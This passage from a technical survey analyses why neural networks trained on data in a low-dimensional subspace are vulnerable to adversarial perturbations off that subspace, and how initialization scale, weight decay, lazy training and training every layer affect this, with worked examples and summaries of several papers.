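If ℓ is a fixed fraction of d and k_y is a fixed fraction of m, the perturbation is at most a constant times the output. If k_y is zero, the bound is infinite, which is correct for the single neuron with a positive output weight.

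The direction v doesn't depend on x₀, which affects only the sign and length of the move. The random events in the proof concern the lengths and overlaps of the frozen components and don't involve x₀. For one favourable draw of the starting weights, moving along v or −v therefore works for every input in P with a nonzero output and k_y of at least 1. Researchers call a perturbation that works on many inputs universal. Since training changes neither the ŵᵢ nor the uᵢ, someone who knew P and the starting weights could calculate v before training, without the labels.

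The direction v includes every neuron, so each one gets its own push in the right direction. The off-subspace gradient, a more obvious choice, adds up the frozen components of only the neurons active at x₀. A move against this gradient pushes an inactive neuron only through accidental overlaps with those components, so the neuron may switch on with the wrong sign and raise the output. Melamed and colleagues could not rule this out. The initial slope along v is moderately less steep than along the gradient. With half the neurons active, v makes an angle of about 45° with the off-subspace gradient, and the initial slope along v is about 71% of the steepest available.

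### The limit on width

The proof requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d),

where log is the natural logarithm. With this condition, the overlaps cancel at most half of the guaranteed push from each neuron's own frozen component. For d = 784 and ℓ = 752, a network with three neurons needs ℓ to be at least 567, which is satisfied. Four neurons need 906. The theorem therefore covers networks of at most three neurons at the size of MNIST images. Replacing 32 by 8 would still ensure that no neuron moves the wrong way, but would raise the limit only to nine.

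The table gives the widest network that the theorem covers at three input sizes, assuming that the data lie exactly in a subspace. We set k_y = 1 for MNIST-sized inputs and k_y = m/4 for the others, which assumes that half the neurons are active and half of those oppose the prediction.

| Inputs | d | ℓ | Largest m | Bound on ‖z‖ for an output of 1 | Input length √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-sized | 784 | 752 | 3 | 35 | 28 |
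| CIFAR-10-sized | 3,072 | 2,856 | 8 | 47 | 55 |
| Colour photographs, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 150,000 | 208 | 45 | 388 |

In the MNIST row, the guaranteed perturbation is longer than the input, so the theorem doesn't show that a small one is enough. The perturbation becomes small relative to the input only when d is much larger, because its length stays roughly constant while the input's length grows as √d. The guarantee also holds only with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d), which is 82% for d = 784.

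Melamed and colleagues call the width condition a technical limitation of their proof, and a rough calculation supports this. As long as no neuron switches on or off, a move of length r along v changes the output by about r(k/m)√(ℓ/d), because the overlaps mostly average out in the sum over neurons. The width affects this estimate only through the fraction of active neurons, k/m. With half of the neurons active and ℓ = 752, the estimated flip distance is 2.0 times the output, whether the network has a hundred neurons or a million.

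With k_y = m/4, the proved bound would be 46 times the output, about 23 times the estimate. All of this gap comes from conservative steps in the proof. Aiming for −N(x₀) when zero would be enough contributes a factor of 2, and ignoring the active neurons that agree with the prediction contributes another 2. Allowing each push to be a quarter of its typical size contributes 4, and allowing v to be longer than usual contributes √2.

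The rough estimate requires most neurons' inputs to keep the same sign. In a wide network, a move of length 2 along v typically changes each neuron's input by about 2/√d, or 0.07 for d = 784. Before training, those inputs typically have size 1 when x₀ has length 28. Few would change sign unless training had left many of them near zero, which the theorem's assumptions don't rule out.

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove a result for wide networks that replace ReLU with a smooth activation whose slope never falls below a positive constant. One example is a smoothed "leaky" ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values. The data again lie in a subspace, and training again does not change the frozen components. If the width is at least of order ℓ and ℓ is a fixed fraction of d, then moving an input within P⊥ by much less than √ℓ changes the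 off-subspace gradient very little relative to the gradient's length. Bubeck and colleagues' lemma, applied to moves within P⊥, then shows that some such move flips the label whenever the output is small compared with √ℓ.

Like the flip theorem for ReLU, this result is informative only for large d. At d = 784, for example, the bound allows a move of length 1 to change the off-subspace gradient by as much as 2.6, although the gradient's length is at most about 1. This example assumes 752 unused directions, 1,000 neurons, an activation whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1, and 99% confidence.

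The same paper explains that smoothness is needed because the random-network proof for ReLU counts the neurons that switch, and in a trained network this number depends on the data and on weights that have adapted to it. The slope also needs a lower bound, or every neuron might be nearly flat at some input and the gradient might vanish. Assuming Gaussian data, or far more neurons than examples, might make both requirements unnecessary. For wide ReLU networks trained on arbitrary data in a subspace, these papers therefore prove that the off-subspace gradient is large, but not that the label flips.

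### How large the outputs become

Every flip distance above is proportional to |N(x₀)|, so a network with very large outputs would be hard to flip. The logistic loss limits how large the outputs get in a feasible training time, because its derivative, L′(q) = −1/(1 + e^q), shrinks towards zero as q, the output times the true label, grows. (The remark in Melamed and colleagues prints an extra factor of q in this derivative, but the conclusion still holds.) For a network that classifies every training example correctly, the margin is the smallest value of q in the training set. When the margin reaches log²(d), the derivative on every example is smaller in magnitude than e^(−log²(d)) = d^(−log d). This bound shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in d, and for d = 784 it is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

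At that rate, a number of steps polynomial in d can't add much to the outputs, so training has effectively stopped. At least one training example has an output equal to the margin, so its output is at most of order log²(d). If ℓ is a fixed fraction of d and k_y is a fixed fraction of m, that example's flip distance is also polylogarithmic in d (bounded by a power of log d), while the input's length is √d.

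This comparison also holds only when d is large. At d = 784, log²(d) is 44, while the input length, √d, is 28. √d overtakes log²(d) only at about d = 5,500.

But log²(d) is a generous upper limit. For a single training example of length √d that keeps half the neurons active, each step raises q by about (ηd/2)/(1 + e^q), so q is roughly log(ηTd/2) after T steps. With η = 0.01 and d = 784, q reaches about 10.6 after ten thousand steps and 15.2 after a million. At an output of 10, the flip distance is roughly 20, which is most of the input's length of 28. For a network of this size, the label is therefore easy to flip off the subspace if training stops with outputs near 1, but much harder to flip once outputs have grown to 10.

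The argument covers only examples whose output is close to the margin, and other inputs may have larger outputs. Melamed and colleagues cite experiments in which over 90% of training inputs lay on the margin, for a two-layer network trained on points drawn uniformly from a sphere, and other work that found a large portion of CIFAR-10 on the margin. Variation in output that comes only from the input's length doesn't weaken the argument. This network has no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles both its output and its flip distance, and the ratio of flip distance to input length stays the same.

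### Networks with entirely random weights

Earlier proofs showed that untrained networks also have small adversarial perturbations. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, consider ReLU networks with Gaussian weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed nonzero input x, following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with high probability. Their proof shows that the gradient's norm is at least a constant throughout a ball around x. When the input has norm √d, the output of a random network is of order 1, so following the gradient changes its sign within a short distance.

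Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for narrow layers in two-layer networks. For ReLU, their theorem covers widths from about d log²(d) up to a limit that grows almost exponentially with a power of d. For an input of length √d, a single gradient step of length about 1 is enough to flip the output's sign. In their simulations, this step flipped the sign for all 10,000 samples once both d and the width exceeded 50. They also note that, for ReLU, the signed sum of all the weight vectors could replace the gradient. This sum is the same for every input, and the direction v is its P⊥ part.

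Later work extended these results to other architectures. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers networks with any constant number of layers whose widths are polynomially related. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that small adversarial perturbations exist in random convolutional networks, but doesn't give a method for finding them.

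None of these theorems applies to a trained network, whose weights have adapted to the data. Training might in principle move the decision boundary away from the inputs within P, and a proof about the starting weights can't exclude that. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the single-step result to "lazy" training, in which a very wide network fits the data while its weights stay close to their starting values. Melamed and colleagues' gradient bound holds however far the pᵢ move, because its proof uses only the ŵᵢ, which are as random after training as before.

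Daniely and Schacham also attacked networks that they had trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. The networks had depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and every image was rescaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 examples, gradient descent found a perturbation a few units long that flipped the network's answer. Frozen components could produce flips at this distance, but the attack was free to move in any direction, so the distances don't show how much of the fragility came from directions off the data subspace.

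## Initialization scale and weight decay

A frozen component keeps its starting size, so smaller starting weights should leave a network less sensitive to moves off the data subspace. Weight decay should help too, because it shrinks these components during training. Melamed and colleagues prove that both reduce the off-subspace gradient and test both in small networks. But changing the initialization scale β also changes how the rest of the network learns, so the overall effect on robustness is harder to predict.

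### How the off-subspace gradient depends on β

Take the same two-layer ReLU network, with k of its m neurons active at an input x₀ in P, but draw the first-layer weights with standard deviation β instead of 1/√d. The average squared length of the off-subspace gradient then changes from kℓ/(md) to kℓβ²/m. A sum of ℓ squared Gaussians exceeds twice its average with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16). With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the gradient's length is therefore at most

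β√(2kℓ/m).

The earlier lower bound becomes β√(kℓ/(2m)), half the upper bound, so the off-subspace gradient is proportional to β up to a factor of 2.

With d = 784, ℓ = 752 and half the neurons active, the upper bound is 27.4β. The standard scale, β = 1/√d, gives a bound of 0.98. Melamed and colleagues propose β = 1/(d√2), which is about 40 times smaller and gives 0.025. Since k can't exceed m and ℓ can't exceed d, this choice keeps the bound at or below 1/√d for any data subspace. At a slope of 1/√d, reducing an output of 1 to zero requires moving the input a distance of √d, which is the length of a typical input.

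Neurons may still switch on or off along the way, but we can work out the effect on flip distances directly. For a move z in P⊥, the output is

N(x₀ + z) = Σ uᵢσ(pᵢ · x₀ + ŵᵢ · z).

This output doesn't change if we divide every frozen component ŵᵢ by c and multiply z by c. So if the frozen components shrink by a factor of c and nothing else changes, every off-subspace flip distance grows by exactly a factor of c, regardless of the width or how many neurons switch. If c is about 40, the earlier rough estimate of 2 for an output of 1 becomes about 80.

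The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives a worst-case guarantee, since it implies that the move changes the output by at most ‖Ŵz‖, where the rows of Ŵ are the frozen components. A Gaussian matrix of this size rarely stretches any vector by a factor much larger than β(√m + √ℓ). With 1,000 neurons and β = 1/(d√2), this factor is 0.053, so no off-subspace move much shorter than 19 can flip an output of 1. At the standard scale, the guarantee only covers moves shorter than about 0.5.

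Anyone who knows P can remove the frozen components after training by projecting each first-layer weight vector onto P. This leaves every output on P unchanged, and moving an input in a direction in P⊥ no longer affects the network's output.

### How fast weight decay shrinks the frozen part

Weight decay adds ½λ‖wᵢ‖² to the loss for each first-layer weight vector, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of this term is λwᵢ. In P⊥ the data contribute nothing, so one step of gradient descent gives

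ŵᵢ(t + 1) = ŵᵢ(t) − ηλŵᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλ)ŵᵢ(t).

After T steps, (1 − ηλ)^T of the frozen component remains, and the bound on the off-subspace gradient shrinks by the same factor. Melamed and colleagues describe this as equivalent to starting at scale (1 − ηλ)^T/√d and training without a penalty, but the equivalence holds only for the frozen components. Within P, the penalty competes with the data at every step and changes what the network learns.

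With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, for example, the frozen component loses 0.005% of its length per step. In batches of 128, 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take 39,100 steps, after which 14% of the starting length remains. To match the effect of starting at 1/(d√2), the remaining fraction must fall to 1/√(2d). For d = 3,072 this is 1.3%, which takes about 87,000 steps, or 223 passes.

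These figures assume a constant step size and no momentum. If the step size falls during training, the remaining fraction is about e^(−λS), where S is the sum of all the step sizes. With momentum at the common setting of 0.9, each step includes nine-tenths of the previous one, so the weights shrink about ten times as fast.

| Training with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 | Steps | Frozen component remaining |
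|---|---|---|
| Constant step size | 39,100 | 14% |
| Step size falling linearly to zero | 39,100 | 38% |
| Constant step size, momentum 0.9 | 39,100 | 0.0000003% |
| Constant step size | 87,000 | 1.3% |

With momentum, an ordinary amount of weight decay removes the frozen components almost completely. If a network trained this way is still fragile off the data subspace, leftover starting weights can't be the reason. Training on noisy inputs also acts on these weights, but weight decay doesn't require changing the data.

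### Experiments with smaller starts and weight decay

Melamed and colleagues first used datasets small enough to plot, including one with seven points evenly spaced on the line y = x from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons until its margin reached 0.3. Unlike in the theorem, they trained both layers and gave the neurons biases. With PyTorch's default initial weights, a fairly small move perpendicular to the line crossed the decision boundary. Dividing the initial weights by 3 moved the boundary much further away, and so did weight decay with λ = 0.005. At their step size of 0.02, the frozen component should halve about every 6,900 steps according to the formula, so this much weight decay has little effect on it in a short run.

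The same pattern appeared in a network with five layers of weights trained on the same seven points, either when the initial weights in every layer were divided by 3 or when λ = 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover networks that deep.

A two-dimensional example used 25 points on a grid in three-dimensional space and a network with 4,000 neurons. Reducing the variance of the first-layer starting weights from 1/3 to 1/36 moved the boundary away from the grid, as did applying weight decay with λ = 0.8 to the first layer in a separate run. But the grid lies in the plane z = 0.5, which doesn't pass through the origin, so the points span all three dimensions. Each gradient step changes a neuron's z-weight by half as much as its bias, so no weight direction stays frozen at its starting value. A second version puts the grid in the plane z = 0, where the z-weights receive no gradient from the data. With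 400 neurons, either dividing the starting weights by 3 or applying weight decay of 0.005 made the boundary almost perpendicular to the data plane.

In a larger experiment, Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and another on MNIST images projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided only the first layer's starting weights by a range of factors. After training, they attacked 200 random points with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in many small steps. They ran separate attacks within the data subspace, within its orthogonal complement, and without restriction.

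Smaller initial weights increased the distance needed for a successful attack when the attack was unrestricted or confined to directions off the subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. This is good evidence that the initial weights control how fragile a trained network is off the subspace. It doesn't show how large the effect is for ordinary images, because projecting MNIST made the data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Haldar and colleagues found in their own experiments that smaller initial weights helped only slightly.

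Attacks within the subspace also limit how much smaller starts can help. For a linear model, let D_P be the flip distance within P, D⊥ the distance within P⊥, and D the unrestricted distance. Pythagoras gives

1/D² = 1/D_P² + 1/D⊥².

If D_P = 5 and D⊥ = 2, the unrestricted distance is 1.86. Making the frozen component ten times smaller raises D⊥ to 20 but raises the unrestricted distance only to 4.85. Shrinking it further would barely increase the distance, because an attacker can always flip the label with a move of length 5 within the subspace.

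### Large starts and lazy training

So far we have shrunk only the frozen components. In practice, β also sets the starting size of the components in P, which training does change. Small adjustments are enough to fit the data if these components start large, whereas training determines most of their final value if they start small.

Suppose we train only the first layer of a network with 1,000 neurons, half of them active, to raise its output by 1 on one input of length 28. Each active neuron's weights have to move by about 0.0023 along that input's direction. With β = 1/28, a neuron's starting weight along that direction is typically 0.036, so the adjustment is about 6% of the starting weight and few neurons switch on or off. With β = 1/(784√2), the starting weight is typically 0.0009, so the same adjustment is about 2.5 times the starting weight and the data largely determine which neurons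 are active.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) uses the term lazy training for cases where the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. It shows that almost any model can train this way if an explicit scale factor is large enough and the starting output is close to zero. In its example of a two-layer ReLU network, lazy training occurs when the starting weights have large variance. Researchers often describe lazy training as a property of very wide networks, which in the infinite-width limit amount to regression with a fixed kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) recounts that later work treated the initialization scale as the main factor. In the opposite case, called feature learning, the neurons turn towards directions that matter for the task.

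### Robustness under lazy training

The single-step theorem by Wang and colleagues covers two-layer ReLU networks in which each neuron's weight vector stays within a constant divided by √m of its initial value. The weights start with standard deviation 1 and the inputs have length 1, which is equivalent to β = 1/√d with inputs of length √d. With high probability, a single step whose length is of order 1/√d flips the label of a given input. This holds for all such weights at once, so no training method that keeps the weights within that distance can prevent it, including training on adversarial examples.

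The theorem requires the width to be at least of order d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24). If the unspecified constants are 1, no width meets both conditions unless d exceeds about three million. The evidence for networks of ordinary size therefore comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Networks with widths from 1,000 to 100,000 were trained to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart, at resolutions from 25 to 784 pixels. Training stopped if any neuron left the allowed region. Every network had a test error below 1%, and the relative size of the smallest gradient step that flipped a label fell as 1/√d, as predicted. Letting the neurons move further increased the distance needed to flip a label. But a looser limit also allows longer training, which raises the outputs, so this result alone doesn't show that leaving the lazy regime improves robustness.

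In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, Wang and colleagues trained on adversarial examples and pulled the weights back into the allowed region after each step. With perturbations of length 0.2 on images of length 1, accuracy under attack was zero when the neurons had to stay well within 25/√m of their starting weights. When they could move slightly further, the trained networks withstood the attack completely. For 1,000 neurons this limit is 0.79, or 3% of a typical weight vector's starting length of 28. The networks could therefore become robust without their neurons moving far, but only with a different kind of training. Adversarial examples have components off the data subspace, so training on them can change weights that ordinary training leaves frozen.

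Wang and colleagues' attack can move in any direction, so how much of it leaves the data subspace depends on how much of the gradient lies in P⊥. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert study attacks confined to a subspace of the input space in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). A random k-dimensional subspace contains about √(k/d) of a given gradient's length. If a lazily trained network's gradient stays close to random, P⊥ contains about 98% of its length for ℓ = 752 and d = 784, so an unrestricted gradient step lies almost entirely off the data subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that, when the gradient varies smoothly enough, an attacker confined to a subspace containing a fraction α of the gradient can reach the boundary within about 2/α times the distance estimated from the slope alone.

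Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, study inputs that vary in every direction. Their networks use a squared activation instead of ReLU and learn a quadratic target from unlimited Gaussian data. They measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the input gradient. If gradient descent fully trains the first layer, the network converges to the best approximation of the target that its width allows, regardless of its random initialization. If it has at least as many neurons as input coordinates, it becomes exactly as sensitive as the target.

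Dohmatob and Bietti state that, in lazy training, the network's initial random function leaves the average test error unchanged but adds its own sensitivity to that of the trained network. In their simulations with 450 input coordinates and a million examples, a large random initialization likewise raised the sensitivity but not the test error.

The two halves of this result conflict when the network has at least as many neurons as input coordinates, because the formula then gives a test error of zero. A quadratic function that matches a quadratic target on all Gaussian inputs must equal that target and have its gradient everywhere, so initialization can't leave any extra sensitivity. Initialization can add sensitivity without affecting a perfect fit only if the data don't vary in some directions, as when all inputs lie in a subspace.

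### Width, depth and other starting schemes

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analyse how initialization interacts with width and depth. They measure the first-order change in a network's output under a random perturbation of the input. For lazily trained ReLU networks, their upper bound on this change is proportional to β, the standard deviation of the first layer's initial weights. Melamed and colleagues' bound is also proportional to β, but applies only to moves off the subspace.

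As the width m grows, the bound rises, peaks at m = L³/2 for a network with L layers (500 neurons per layer for ten layers), then falls and levels off. If the weights in the later layers start with variance 1/m (LeCun initialization), the bound improves with depth because each additional layer multiplies its depth factor by 0.71. For ten layers, this factor is 1/16. If the weights start with variance 2/m (Kaiming initialization), the factor disappears and the bound gets worse with depth. For two-layer networks outside the lazy regime, Zhu and colleagues find that width helps during early training.

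These results provide little evidence about adversarial examples. An upper bound doesn't show that a network is ever that sensitive, and a random perturbation is much weaker than one an attacker chooses. The measure also falls if all the outputs shrink by the same factor, although that doesn't move the decision boundary.

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derive a bound that covers worst-case perturbations and any number of layers. For a perturbation of length at most ε, the output changes by at most ε times a product over the layers. Each layer contributes

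2^t‖W(0)‖ + 2^(t+1)‖W*‖,

where t is the number of training epochs, W(0) is the layer's starting weight matrix and W* is the one towards which training converges. The bound rises with the starting weights, but for two layers and 100 epochs the powers of 2 alone contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰. It is therefore far too loose to predict how robust a real network is. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small step size gives much slower growth.

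They also give a version for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction. The starting weights then contribute (1 − μ/M)^t‖W(0)‖, where M is the largest curvature, so their influence fades with training. A loss on data in a subspace is flat along the frozen components, so μ is zero and the factor stays at 1. Weight decay gives those directions a curvature of λ. With step size η = 1/M, the factor becomes (1 − ηλ)^t, the same as in Melamed and colleagues' theorem.

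Most of Ennadir and colleagues' experiments use graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. They trained two-layer versions on Cora and CiteSeer, collections of scientific papers linked by citations, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacks changed 10% to 40% of the links. A larger variance in the starting weights made the attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 percentage points when they changed 30% or 40% of the links. Scaling up uniform or orthogonal starting weights had the same effect. Longer training first raised accuracy under attack, then lowered it, while accuracy on unchanged graphs levelled off.

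The difference was larger for an ordinary network trained on MNIST. Four initialization schemes gave similar accuracy on clean images, but at an attack size of 0.1 the best and worst were about 60 percentage points apart. However, the schemes differed in every layer, and the experiment didn't separate perturbations within the data subspace from those outside it. Frozen components could account for some of the difference, but so could changes in what the network learned.

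### Small starts and feature learning

With small enough starting weights, the data can determine nearly all of a neuron's final direction. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a two-layer ReLU network that learns a linear target from Gaussian inputs. SGD trains both layers on one example at a time, without weight decay. With four or more neurons, infinitely many arrangements fit the target perfectly, and in most of them the neurons point in directions other than the target's. But when the weights start small enough, every neuron ends up close to the target direction or its opposite.

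The neurons turn while the network's output is still negligible. During this phase the error is almost equal to the target, so it pulls each neuron along the target direction with a strength that doesn't depend on the neuron's angle. A neuron's first-layer weight in that direction and its output weight reinforce each other, so both grow exponentially. The part of the neuron perpendicular to the target direction receives no such pull, so it stays near its initial size and becomes a smaller share of the neuron as the neuron grows.

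The inputs in this theorem vary in every direction, so no weights are strictly frozen, but some of the random initialization survives because the target depends on only one direction. A smaller initialization makes this leftover matter less. Define a neuron's strength as the length of its first-layer weight vector times the size of its output weight. If the starting strength is of order s⁴, the final angle to the target direction is at most of order s log(1/s). Dividing the starting strength by 10,000 tightens this bound by somewhat less than a factor of ten. Tsikouras and colleagues don't study attacks, but if all of a network's neurons point along the target direction, its input gradient does too, so the network responds very little to moves in other directions.

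### Very small starts can stall deep networks

Very small starting weights can slow down training. He and colleagues calculate the delay for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L weight matrices with no activation function between them. The result is still a linear model, f(x) = w · x, but w is now a product of all the layers. If the layers start balanced, meaning that neighbouring layers have matching sizes, and the step size is very small, w moves at a speed of order ‖w‖^(2−2/L) near the origin. When ‖w‖ starts at a small value ε, covering a distance of ε/2 therefore takes a time of at least order

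ε^(2/L − 1).

With two layers, the exponent is zero, so the time needed to grow by half does not depend on ε. Growth is then roughly exponential, and a smaller initialization adds only a logarithmic delay. With ten layers, the exponent is −0.8, and a network that starts 100 times closer to the origin takes at least 40 times as long to leave it.

Small weights in every layer make the delay much worse, because their effects multiply. Dividing the weights in all L layers by c divides ε by c^L and multiplies the minimum escape time by c^(L−2). For c = 3, the escape time grows 27-fold with five layers and more than 6,500-fold with ten.

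A network can also stall if it starts far from the origin. He and colleagues simulated a ten-layer network on two-dimensional inputs that varied mostly along one axis, with w starting at (−2, 1). The best weight along the main axis was about 3, so the first coordinate of w had to change sign. On the way, w came close to the origin and stayed there for about 60,000 iterations.

The network in Melamed and colleagues' theorems avoids this problem because its output weights are fixed, so the gradient for the first layer doesn't shrink with β. The first layer can therefore start very small without training slowing down near the origin, but training would slow down if the output weights also started small and had to be trained.

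## Training every layer: what stays fixed and what changes

Melamed and colleagues prove their theorems with the output weights fixed, but in practice training changes every layer. The frozen components still don't move, because the gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a multiple of the input whatever the later layers do. But the later layers determine how much each frozen component affects the output, so the network's response off the data subspace can change during training.

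### Fixed vectors with trained coefficients

Take the two-layer ReLU network again and let the output weights uᵢ train along with the first layer. After T steps, the off-subspace gradient at a point x₀ in P is

Σ uᵢ(T) ŵᵢ, summed over the active neurons.

The vectors ŵᵢ keep their random initial values. Training sets the coefficients uᵢ(T) and, by changing the pᵢ, determines which neurons are active.

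With Gaussian initialization, the trained coefficients and the set of active neurons are independent of the ŵᵢ, for the same reason as with fixed output weights. The average squared length of the off-subspace gradient is then ℓβ² times the sum of uᵢ(T)² over the active neurons. If training doubles the active neurons' output weights, the typical off-subspace gradient doubles.

For example, suppose the only training input is (1, 0, 0), with target 3.75 and the squared loss. The network has two neurons:

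N(x) = u₁σ(a₁x₁ + x₂) + u₂σ(a₂x₁ + x₃).

The frozen components are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the coordinates (x₂, x₃). Let u₁, a₁ and a₂ start at 1 and u₂ at −1. The output at the training input is then 0, and the off-subspace gradient is (1, −1), with length 1.41.

Because the output is too low, training enlarges u₁ and a₁ and shrinks u₂ and a₂. With very small steps, it multiplies the first pair by some factor c and divides the second pair by the same factor. The output is then c² − 1/c², which reaches 3.75 at c = 2. The trained network is

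N(x) = 2σ(2x₁ + x₂) − 0.5σ(0.5x₁ + x₃).

The off-subspace gradient is now (2, −0.5), with length 2.06. It is 46% longer than at the start and has turned by 31°, although no frozen weight has changed. Moving the input a distance of 1.82 off the subspace brings the output to zero.

If the output weights had stayed at 1 and −1, training would have raised a₁ to 3.75 and lowered a₂ to zero, where the second neuron switches off. The off-subspace gradient would have been (1, 0) and the flip distance 2.65.

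Training can also shorten the off-subspace gradient. Retraining the final network towards a target of 0 would reverse all these changes.

A larger gradient doesn't necessarily make the label easier to flip, because the output may have grown too. Suppose training multiplies every pᵢ and every uᵢ by c. Outputs on P grow by a factor of c², but the off-subspace gradient grows only by a factor of c, and every off-subspace flip distance grows by a factor of exactly c. If only the output weights grow, all by the same factor, the flip distances don't change.

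### Bounding the change in output

He et al. state the freezing result (Lemma 3.1) for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, with biases, trained by full-batch or stochastic gradient descent. Their Theorem 3.1 bounds how much the output can change off the subspace when the network has one hidden layer and every weight trains.

Move every input by the same vector z in P⊥, and integrate the squared change in output over all inputs in P with coordinates between −1 and 1. For neuron i, with bias bᵢ, this quantity is at most

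(ŵᵢ · z)² ‖∇hᵢ‖² / ‖pᵢ‖² + C uᵢ² |ŵᵢ · z|³ / (3‖pᵢ‖).

Here hᵢ(x) = uᵢσ(pᵢ · x + bᵢ) is the neuron's contribution on P, ‖∇hᵢ‖² is the integral of its squared slope, and C is the size of the largest flat slice through the cube of inputs.

The first term covers inputs where the neuron is already active. The neuron's slope there is uᵢpᵢ, so ‖pᵢ‖ cancels and leaves uᵢ²(ŵᵢ · z)² times the volume of those inputs. The second term covers inputs where the move switches the neuron on or off. These inputs form a strip of width |ŵᵢ · z|/‖pᵢ‖, across which the change in output rises from zero to |uᵢ ŵᵢ · z|. Averaging the square of that change over the strip gives the factor 1/3.

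The theorem adds these bounds over the neurons, but the printed sum can be too small. Two identical neurons change the output twice as much as one, so the squared change is four times as large, while the sum only doubles. Multiplying the sum by the number of neurons gives a valid bound. The extra factor is rarely needed when the frozen components are independent and random, because the neurons' changes mostly don't line up.

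In deeper networks, the change passes through more layers. ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so a layer with weight matrix W can lengthen the change by a factor of at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. Each layer after the second therefore multiplies the bound on the squared change by ‖W‖². Three such layers with ‖W‖ = 2 multiply it by 64. This is the worst case, and trained layers may pass on much less. But He and colleagues point out that even a narrow layer won't necessarily filter out the change, because the training examples contain no such change for the network to learn to discard.

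An experiment tested the bound on inputs with three coordinates that vary and two that are always zero. Every first-layer neuron started with weight η on both zero coordinates. When inputs were moved along these coordinates, the average squared change in output grew in proportion to η² and to the squared size of the move, as predicted, in networks of several depths. This confirms the scaling but can't show how far random frozen weights would cancel, because the frozen weights here were all identical.

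In another experiment, an L2 penalty made the output more stable off the subspace but raised the test loss, even though the test points lay off the subspace. The drop in accuracy outweighed the gain in stability.

### A demonstration on MNIST

He and colleagues also illustrate the freezing result with a network that classifies 98.14% of MNIST test images correctly. They took the direction v along which the images vary least, where the variance is 5.26 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than along the main direction. Some pixels are black in every image, so the smallest variance should be exactly zero, and the finite ratio probably comes from rounding.

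Adding s vvᵀ to the first-layer weight matrix changes the weights only along v. One experiment combined this change with moving an image of a 2 by tv. When t = 0, the network's output for the digit 2 stayed the same for every s. The output changed only when the image moved along v.

The image therefore gives training no information about the weights along v. But He and colleagues chose s themselves after training, so the demonstration doesn't measure how much the network's own weights left over from initialization affect its answers.

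### Deep linear networks

In a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₁x = w · x, training doesn't change the part of W₁ that acts on P⊥. It can still change w⊥, the off-subspace part of the end-to-end weight vector, because w⊥ also depends on the later matrices.

The simplest case has two layers and one hidden neuron, so w = av for a number a and a vector v. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. By the chain rule, the gradient is ag for v and v · g for a. In the limit of very small steps, and measuring time so that the step size drops out,

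dw/dt = −a²g − (v · g)v.

Since g is a weighted sum of training inputs, it has no component in P⊥. The off-subspace part of w therefore changes only through the second term, and w⊥(t) = a(t)v⊥. Training changes the scalar a(t) but leaves the vector v⊥ fixed.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derive the flow for any number of layers. For a single output and no weight decay, it is

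dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/L) [g + (L − 1)(w · g)w/‖w‖²].

The derivation assumes a balanced start, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers. Taking the part in P⊥ removes the first term again and leaves

dw⊥/dt = −(L − 1)‖w‖^(−2/L)(w · g) w⊥.

The factor multiplying w⊥ is a scalar, so w⊥ keeps its direction and only its length changes. When L = 1, the right-hand side is zero, as in ordinary linear regression.

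We can also calculate the length exactly. The flow gives

d log‖w‖/dt = −L‖w‖^(−2/L)(w · g),

and the equation for w⊥ gives the same expression with L − 1 in place of L. Therefore

‖w⊥(T)‖ / ‖w⊥(0)‖ = (‖w(T)‖ / ‖w(0)‖)^(1−1/L).

The off-subspace part grows if training lengthens w and shrinks if training shortens it.

Theorem 2.4 of He and colleagues gives the outcome for two sets of starting points. Let w* be the solution within P. If w starts on the far side of a certain plane through w*, as seen from the origin, the off-subspace part shrinks. If w_P starts inside an ellipsoid with the origin and w* at opposite ends, the off-subspace part grows. Both results assume that w_P doesn't cross the ellipsoid's surface during training. In the first case, the upper bound on the off-subspace part's final length falls as the network gets deeper.

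The table applies the exact formula to two coordinates, where the data determine the first weight to be 1 and leave the second unused.

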